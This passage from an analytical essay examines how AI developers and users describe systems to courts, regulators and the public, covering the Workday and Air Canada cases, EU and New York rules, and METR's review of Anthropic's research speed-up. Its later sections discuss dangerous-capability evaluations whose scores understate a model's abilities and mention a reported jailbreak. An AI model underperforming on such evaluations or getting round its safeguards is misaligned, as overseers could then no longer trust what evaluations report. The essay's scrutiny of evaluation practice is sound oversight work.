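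More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up the existing group. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from all the employers, although 112 had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not.

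This comparison is awkward for the plaintiffs because it suggests that the AI played no part in many of the rejections. But it draws on people who joined a lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, so it cannot show whether the features made a rejection more likely. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

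In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the discount. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

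The tribunal ruled in February 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

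Workday's argument that its software was only a tool would have moved responsibility away from the company, and so would Air Canada's opposite approach of exaggerating its chatbot's independence. The tribunal's decision in the Air Canada case does not bind other courts. Workday's argument has so far failed to get the company dismissed from *Mobley*, but the case has not reached trial, so no jury has considered it.

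### What companies say about jobs

Companies have a reason to use modest language with workers who fear for their jobs. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon, whose robotics team aimed to automate 75% of the company's operations. The team expected automation to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. In the documents, staff considered replacing "automation" and "AI" with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", which suggests a machine that collaborates with people.

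Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, and that it was not telling executives to avoid particular terms. The documents show that some employees considered softer wording, but not that Amazon adopted it. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said plainly in a published memo to employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.

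Many companies say that AI will "augment" workers rather than replace them. In Workday's February 2025 announcement, a Salesforce executive spoke of helping businesses "augment employee bases with always-on digital labor". That May, when Salesforce reported its quarterly results, its finance chief, Robin Washington, said the company viewed its AI agents as assistants but that they would let it hire fewer people. Moving about 500 customer-service workers to other roles would save $50 million. By September, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, was saying that Salesforce had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000.

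Describing software as something that "augments" workers can be accurate for everyone who keeps their job and still mislead the workforce. Suppose the software lets each support worker handle 50% more cases, and the number of cases stays the same. A team of 100 then needs only 67 people. The software is a useful assistant for all 67, but that description leaves out the 33 jobs that are no longer needed, which the workers mainly wanted to know about.

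Investors may also hear the less accurate account. Investors like savings, so a company has reason to credit AI with job cuts it would have made anyway. A fair comparison needs figures for cases, staff and the work that customers or contractors took over.

Playing down AI can also backfire. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla asked 401 Americans to judge a fictional health insurer. Participants thought worse of the insurer when it falsely denied using AI than when its denial was true. Falsely claiming to use AI had no significant effect on their opinion. They were judging an insurer that had given them less coverage than they hoped for, so workers may react differently to an employer.

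### The case for modest names

Modest names are often accurate. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of the long jobs, so a customer who used it for such work would need someone to check the results. A company that calls the product an "assistant" warns the customer of this and may encourage checking. It would also be unfair to criticise Tesla for exaggerating in a product name and then criticise other companies for choosing cautious names.

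Some critics of the industry prefer the word "tool". Leach quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who regards "AI" as a marketing term and "a way to dodge accountability". She thinks the term makes machines sound like independent thinkers when they are "tools that are created and used by people and companies". Air Canada's defence fits this criticism. But Bender's description includes the companies that create the tools as well as the people who use them, whereas Workday's comparison with Microsoft Word puts all the responsibility on the user.

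### Can a human review each decision?

A practical test of whether "assistant" is a cautious label or an understatement is whether a human can actually review each decision before it takes effect. The reviewer needs to see the case and have the time and authority to change the outcome. A program that drafts an email for its user to read and send is an assistant by this test, however good its drafts are. Air Canada's chatbot was not, because no employee saw its answer before Moffatt relied on it.

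Workday's software is a harder case. The company says employers can open every application, so the product seems to pass, but its brief also says that some employers sort applicants into groups and reject them together. Suppose 200 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 30 applications the software graded highest. A human chose everyone who got an interview, but nobody read the other 170 applications, so the software effectively rejected those people. The test therefore has to cover the people a system filters out and how employers use the product, as well as what its settings allow.

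The number of applications does not settle whether "assistant" understates a hiring system. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) cites Workday's figure of 1.1 billion rejections through its software during the period at issue. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024. Divided equally among Workday's more than 11,500 customers, those applications come to about 31,000 a year each, or 124 per working day. One recruiter could spend a minute on each in about two hours. The real burden is heavier for some employers, because large ones receive many more applications and not every customer uses the recruiting product.

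Employers' records would be better evidence than these averages, because they could show how many applications graded "low" a recruiter opened before rejecting them, and how often recruiters went against the grade. If recruiters rarely opened those applications, "tool" understates what the software does, even if Workday has described every setting correctly.

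## How can a developer's own description decide which rules apply?

Many laws impose duties only on products above a certain threshold, and the company that makes or uses a product often supplies the facts that determine which side it falls on. Tesla, for example, kept its software outside California's rules for autonomous vehicles by classifying it as Level 2. Regulators rely on companies for these facts because they cannot inspect every product and a maker usually knows its own product best. But the maker pays for any extra duties, so it has a reason to describe the product as falling below the threshold.

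A company's incentive to misclassify its product depends partly on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the duties would cost the company €200,000, and the regulator has a 5% chance of noticing a wrong classification. The penalty would have to exceed €4 million before misclassifying the product lost the company money on average. This calculation ignores bad publicity and the consciences of the staff, but when fines are small and inspections are rare, compliance depends heavily on both.

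A company can also stay below a rule's threshold honestly, by changing the product. Hiring software that no longer ranks applicants poses less risk than software that does. But if the company changes only the description, the software can avoid the rule while posing the same risk.

### Intended purpose

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration infers the maker's intent from labels, advertisements and other statements. A wristband that encourages its wearer to sleep more is a wellness product, a category Congress exempted in 2016. The same wristband becomes a medical device if its maker advertises it for detecting sleep apnoea.

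The FDA does not always accept the maker's description. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband estimated the wearer's blood pressure. Whoop called this a wellness feature, but the FDA said that a blood pressure reading is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In January 2026 the agency gave makers' claims more weight. Its loosened guidance lets some wearables that estimate blood pressure count as wellness products, provided that their makers do not claim a medical use.

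Congress also exempted some software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the doctor independently review the basis for each recommendation, because the maker must not intend the doctor to rely primarily on the software. The exemption gives makers a good reason to show their software's reasoning. But it depends on what the maker intends and what the doctor can review, and a hurried doctor may accept a recommendation without reviewing its basis.

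The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Under Article 6(3), however, the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) can conclude that its system is not high-risk even if its use is listed. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the current text, the system must not pose a significant risk of harm and must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

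In hiring, a program that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task. A program that grades applicants would be harder to exempt. Its provider might call the grading "preparatory" because a recruiter makes the final decision, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and predicting how well someone will do a job is a common form of profiling. The Act also counts promotional material as evidence of a system's intended purpose, so a regulator may consider a provider's ambitious advertisements even if its instructions describe the software modestly.

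A provider that exempts its own system must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission tried to drop the registration requirement, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on but no longer has to summarise why the system meets it. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but competitors, journalists and applicants will see only the provider's conclusion.

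The same amendments, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only provides "user assistance" or convenience does not count. On its own, this definition would give providers a reason to call their software an assistant. But the legislature added that a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless of how the provider describes it.

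None of this has been tested in practice yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The degree of human involvement

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" have been required to have an independent audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's regulations, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

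The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and two interviews 30% each, but not if the score gets 30% and each interview 35%. The software is identical in both cases, and the score may still determine who gets an interview. Few employers use exact weights, so many must decide for themselves how much their recruiters rely on a score, and nobody outside the company can easily check their answer.

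Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined what employers did with this discretion. Their 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Some of the other employers may not have used such software, and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition, so the missing documents don't show that they broke the law. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no documents cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or violating the law.

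The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7, below the 0.8 that US officials often use as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the software was fair, but *Null Compliance* also raises the possibility that employers with bad results decided the law did not apply to them, which they had a strong reason to do.

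Other evidence suggests that low compliance was part of the problem. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published results from only five companies in September 2023 and reported on how others avoided the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one.

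If all 17 were real violations, the city caught only about 6% of them. At that rate, it would take a penalty of about $170,000 to deter an employer that saved $10,000 by skipping an audit, if money were the only deterrent. The law's fines are at most $1,500 per violation, but each day of use counts separately, so a long violation could become expensive if the city pursued it. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

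Public bodies classify themselves too. A separate state audit in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but that number doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

### OpenAI's argument about GPT-3

Companies also try to influence how legislators classify AI systems. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", OpenAI wrote of its language model, but it added that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people might mistake for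 human work. OpenAI feared that lawmakers would classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and argued that the Act's labelling rules already addressed the risk of deception.

Microsoft and Google had made a related argument, that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks rather than on those that build general-purpose models. All three companies stood to save money. The argument still has merit, because the same model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants, and only the company that uses it for screening knows the applicants and the job. But a business that builds on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it and may be unable to correct its faults.

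In its paper, OpenAI acknowledged the capabilities of GPT-3 that worried officials, so it did not understate what the system could do. It argued that capability alone should not trigger the duties. Time contrasted the paper with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public calls for AI regulation. A company can consistently want regulation in general and oppose a particular rule, but someone who had heard only the speeches would probably not have expected the lobbying.

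The Act that legislators passed in 2024 put general-purpose models in their own category instead of making them high-risk by default. It set extra duties for the most capable models and used computing power to identify them.

### Computing power

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk. Officials would have trouble measuring these capabilities in every new model, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations.

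Developers can estimate this number before they start. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by 6. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens,

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25,

which is above the line. With 8 trillion tokens the result is 9.6 × 10^24, just below it. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross, and to explain how it arrived at its estimate.

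The provider also reports the number of operations used in training, but it has less room to choose a convenient figure than an employer deciding how much its recruiters rely on a score. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days. A run that large would leave records of purchases, rentals and electricity use, which an investigator could compare with the provider's figure.

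A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. Making the argument does not suspend the provider's duties. The provider also cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage the risk rather than evidence that the model doesn't pose one.

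The most direct way for a developer to get an exemption is therefore to show that its model is not among the most advanced. It would have to tell the Commission that the model lags behind the leaders, though it would probably like to tell customers the opposite, and the Commission could compare its claim with the launch announcement. Because "most advanced" has no fixed meaning, a model that was at the frontier when its developer began training it might qualify for an exemption a year later without the developer understating what it can do.

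The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only loosely related to what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training, so a threshold that identifies the strongest models one year may miss dangerous ones later. The EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold and designate a model below 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. For models that act as agents, the Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

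The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Declaring AGI under a contract

Contracts can also depend on a developer's description. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology that followed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies kept changing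 this arrangement.

OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). Unlike under most regulation, OpenAI stood to gain by describing its system as more capable, while Microsoft stood to gain by describing it as less capable. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would not have settled a dispute between them, because it doesn't specify which work counts, how to measure performance, or how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be.

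A 2023 agreement reportedly used a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, although people could still dispute whether a system is able to generate them. But a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that falls far short of human ability, and a far more capable system might earn nothing if its developer never sold it.

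In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. They also made less depend on such a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first.

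The panel's role did not last long. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that Microsoft's non-exclusive licence would run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The companies had spent years looking for a workable definition of AGI before they replaced it with dates.

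### The June 2026 export-control order

A developer that describes its model as very capable can also attract government action. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On 9 June it launched two newer models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for more restricted use. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, and Anthropic withdrew them. It restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

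Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards, so Anthropic's own claims were probably not the immediate cause. It also notes the government's bad relationship with Anthropic, which makes the motive hard to judge. But a jailbreak matters much more when the developer has already said publicly that the ability those safeguards block is dangerous. Other developers may have concluded that being candid about a model's abilities will hurt them.

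The order also shows what can happen when the law sets no threshold. Transformer objects that the government used no formal test or agreed threshold, so Anthropic could not have known in advance which models would be affected. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export regulations a strained fit for access to a model, and notes that the administration itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list in May 2025.

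Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a more predictable procedure, at least on paper. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), it directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and let developers ask whether an unreleased model qualified for oversight. Participation was voluntary. But on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

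The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and Lawfare's analysis reaches a similar conclusion. Without the text, the public can't tell whether a developer's description, a test score or an official's judgement decides how a model reaches the market.

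### Lines that depend less on the description

Legislators can base duties on what a product does instead of what its maker says it is for. The EU did so in July 2026 when it banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December, covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A provider cannot avoid the ban by advertising its product as a general photo editor.

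A rule based on a product's function rather than its stated purpose covers more products, including harmless ones. If New York's law applied to every score that a recruiter sees, employers could no longer avoid it by adjusting weights, but a small firm with a crude keyword filter would also have to pay for an audit. Function can also be as open to dispute as purpose. Providers will disagree with regulators about which safeguards are "reasonable", much as they now disagree about what counts as preparatory work.

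Observed use would be a better guide for software whose effects depend on its users. A regulator could require hiring companies to record how often recruiters open the applications that the software grades poorly, and apply the stricter duties if recruiters rarely open them. The records would cost money to keep and contain personal data. They would also be available only after people had started using the product, when it may already have harmed some of them. That delay is tolerable for a hiring tool that someone can correct, but not for a model that might help with a serious cyberattack.

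Someone other than the developer could instead test a model for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does this before release under agreements with developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the government benchmark in the June executive order could support a workable mandatory system, because it would measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

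Testing requires skilled staff and access to unreleased models. Tests must be replaced often, and a weak one can miss a dangerous ability. Keeping the benchmark classified stops developers from training models on the questions and avoids publishing a guide to dangerous tasks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the result. The James Madison Institute opposes mandatory approval and warns that a future administration could use it as a political weapon.

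The EU's rule for general-purpose models combines several of these methods. A model comes under the stricter duties based on a number that is fairly easy to check, the provider can then try to prove that those duties shouldn't apply, and officials can test the model themselves. This costs less than testing every model and depends less on the provider's wording than Article 6(3) does. But the Commission still needs enough experts to challenge a provider's evidence. The European Parliament and Council were concerned enough about this to urge the Commission, in the July amendments, to give its AI Office adequate staff and money.

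## Do frontier developers understate dangerous capabilities?

Developers themselves set most of the thresholds for dangerous abilities in frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists such abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for models that have them. The developer then tests its own model and announces whether it reaches the threshold. If the model falls below it, the developer avoids the cost of the safeguards and a possible delay to the launch.

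### How a developer decides that a model is below a threshold

To assess a dangerous capability, a developer chooses tests, tries to get the model's best performance on them, compares the scores with a cut-off, interprets the comparison and publishes a result. Any of these steps can cause the result to understate the capability, even if every published sentence is true.

Developers cannot safely test whether a model helps people build weapons by having someone build one, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work or hacking exercises on practice networks. An easy test can rule out danger, because a model that fails basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through harder work. It can no longer do this once models answer nearly all the questions. The tests may also leave out the tasks that matter most.

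The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance in a test. A model may score badly because it lacked a tool, gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format, all of which a determined user could fix. Stein-Perlman (2025) collected examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, which differs from Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models differ from each other. Anthropic did note that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. In another case, researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts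 that Meta's model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown that.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts can easily produce a rise of that size. If a model completes a task in 15% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in eight is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%.

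Reporting a model's results from a single attempt can understate the risk from dangerous abilities, even though quoting the best of several attempts overstates a product to customers. Attackers who can see at once whether their code has broken into a system can keep trying until something works. Someone who can't tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one gains much less from extra attempts. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten tries at each research task and count one success as a pass, because it thought developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. By the time of Stein-Perlman's critique, it was reporting single attempts, and so was OpenAI.

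A capability threshold is of little use if nobody outside the company knows where it is. OpenAI said its models were below its threshold for hacking partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of those exercises, and OpenAI had not said what score would be sufficient.

Scores are hardest to interpret when they are close to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50 and a model scores 48, with a standard error of 5. The developer can truthfully write that the model scored below the cut-off. But if the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the model, there is about a one-in-three chance that its true score is above 50.

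The developer also decides which doubts to mention when it publishes the result. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a biology test, valid for ruling out danger because the model's scores were so high. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic did not repeat this in its report on the Claude 4 models, and said only that they were below the threshold.

### A strong score read as reassuring

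Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies did not explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model is the clearest case. OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation". OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which kept them below its "high" threshold. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what result would have led to a different one.

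OpenAI's conclusion can reasonably be defended. Written tests measure knowledge, and a novice with excellent written advice may still fail at the laboratory bench. The phrase "on the cusp" is also a warning. But if OpenAI was relying on the difference between written and practical skill, it needed to tell readers, because the scores alone supported the opposite conclusion. The case shows that OpenAI failed to support its conclusion, which is a less serious fault than reaching a false one.

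Google DeepMind disclosed even less. It said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, and published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that published scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens. One reader defended the companies' high cut-offs, arguing that the tests, unlike real work, did not require long-term memory or learning on the job. But the reader could not see why, in that case, Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous but not Sonnet 4.

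### What companies have changed since

In August 2025 Stein-Perlman published a follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and they now argued that safeguards made the models safe to release. A developer that already assumes its model is dangerous has less to gain from a low score on capability tests, but outsiders then have to judge whether the safeguards work.

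That summer OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" from METR about the testing of GPT-5. The answers increased METR's confidence that the capability measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports in 2026. In the first, from February, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vague, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially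 before fully automating it. This possibility became the subject of a larger dispute later that year.

### Anthropic's research speed-up

Faster AI research worries safety researchers because it leaves less time to notice and fix problems between models. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than another factor such as extra computing power.

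Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than twofold.

METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

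In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

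Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have thought that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, when the private version showed that it might have. The public version was therefore a small understatement. It is weak evidence of an intent to mislead, because Anthropic itself gave METR the private version.

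### What METR found, and what Anthropic redacted

METR's staff also spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing researchers. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

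Most of the public evidence comes from a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's figure does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, because METR and Anthropic use different baselines. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% faster than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.7. It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed perhaps 80%. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to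 1.8 times the old one. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but the numbers are uncertain enough to allow others.

Outsiders cannot investigate much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

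Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra notes that in the same week METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic counted the threshold as met, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because expecting the speed-up is enough to meet the threshold.

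### Larger numbers for the same speed-up

Anthropic has also published figures that critics thought were too high. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users among its staff reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3. In a thread reposted by the forum user wunan, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected these reports were inflated, but complained that Anthropic had offered little evidence ruling out a dramatic acceleration. After a later report that Claude Mythos had made staff four times more productive, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked how the survey question was worded and how long people spent answering it. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by only about 1.6 times.

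Code output is another measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could get done. This inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

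By October, staff were estimating in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This can be consistent with overall progress that is only twice as fast. Progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, and computing power grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods:

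2² = 4 and 3² = 9.

The labour speed-up would therefore need to be four to nine times at the start, and more later as the easy discoveries run out. Cotra's guess for October is about ten times. The model is very simple, but it shows how a company could tell recruits "12 times" and a regulator "about 2" while describing the same situation, so each audience needs to know what the number measures.

### Models the public has not seen

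A developer can describe every released model accurately and still leave the public with an outdated idea of the developer's capabilities, because its staff may already be using a stronger model. The speed-up in Anthropic's progress is much clearer when its unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

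METR placed models on its timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful details in the assessment. A timeline based on release dates would have left out models that Anthropic never released. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for these models and did not ask to try them itself.

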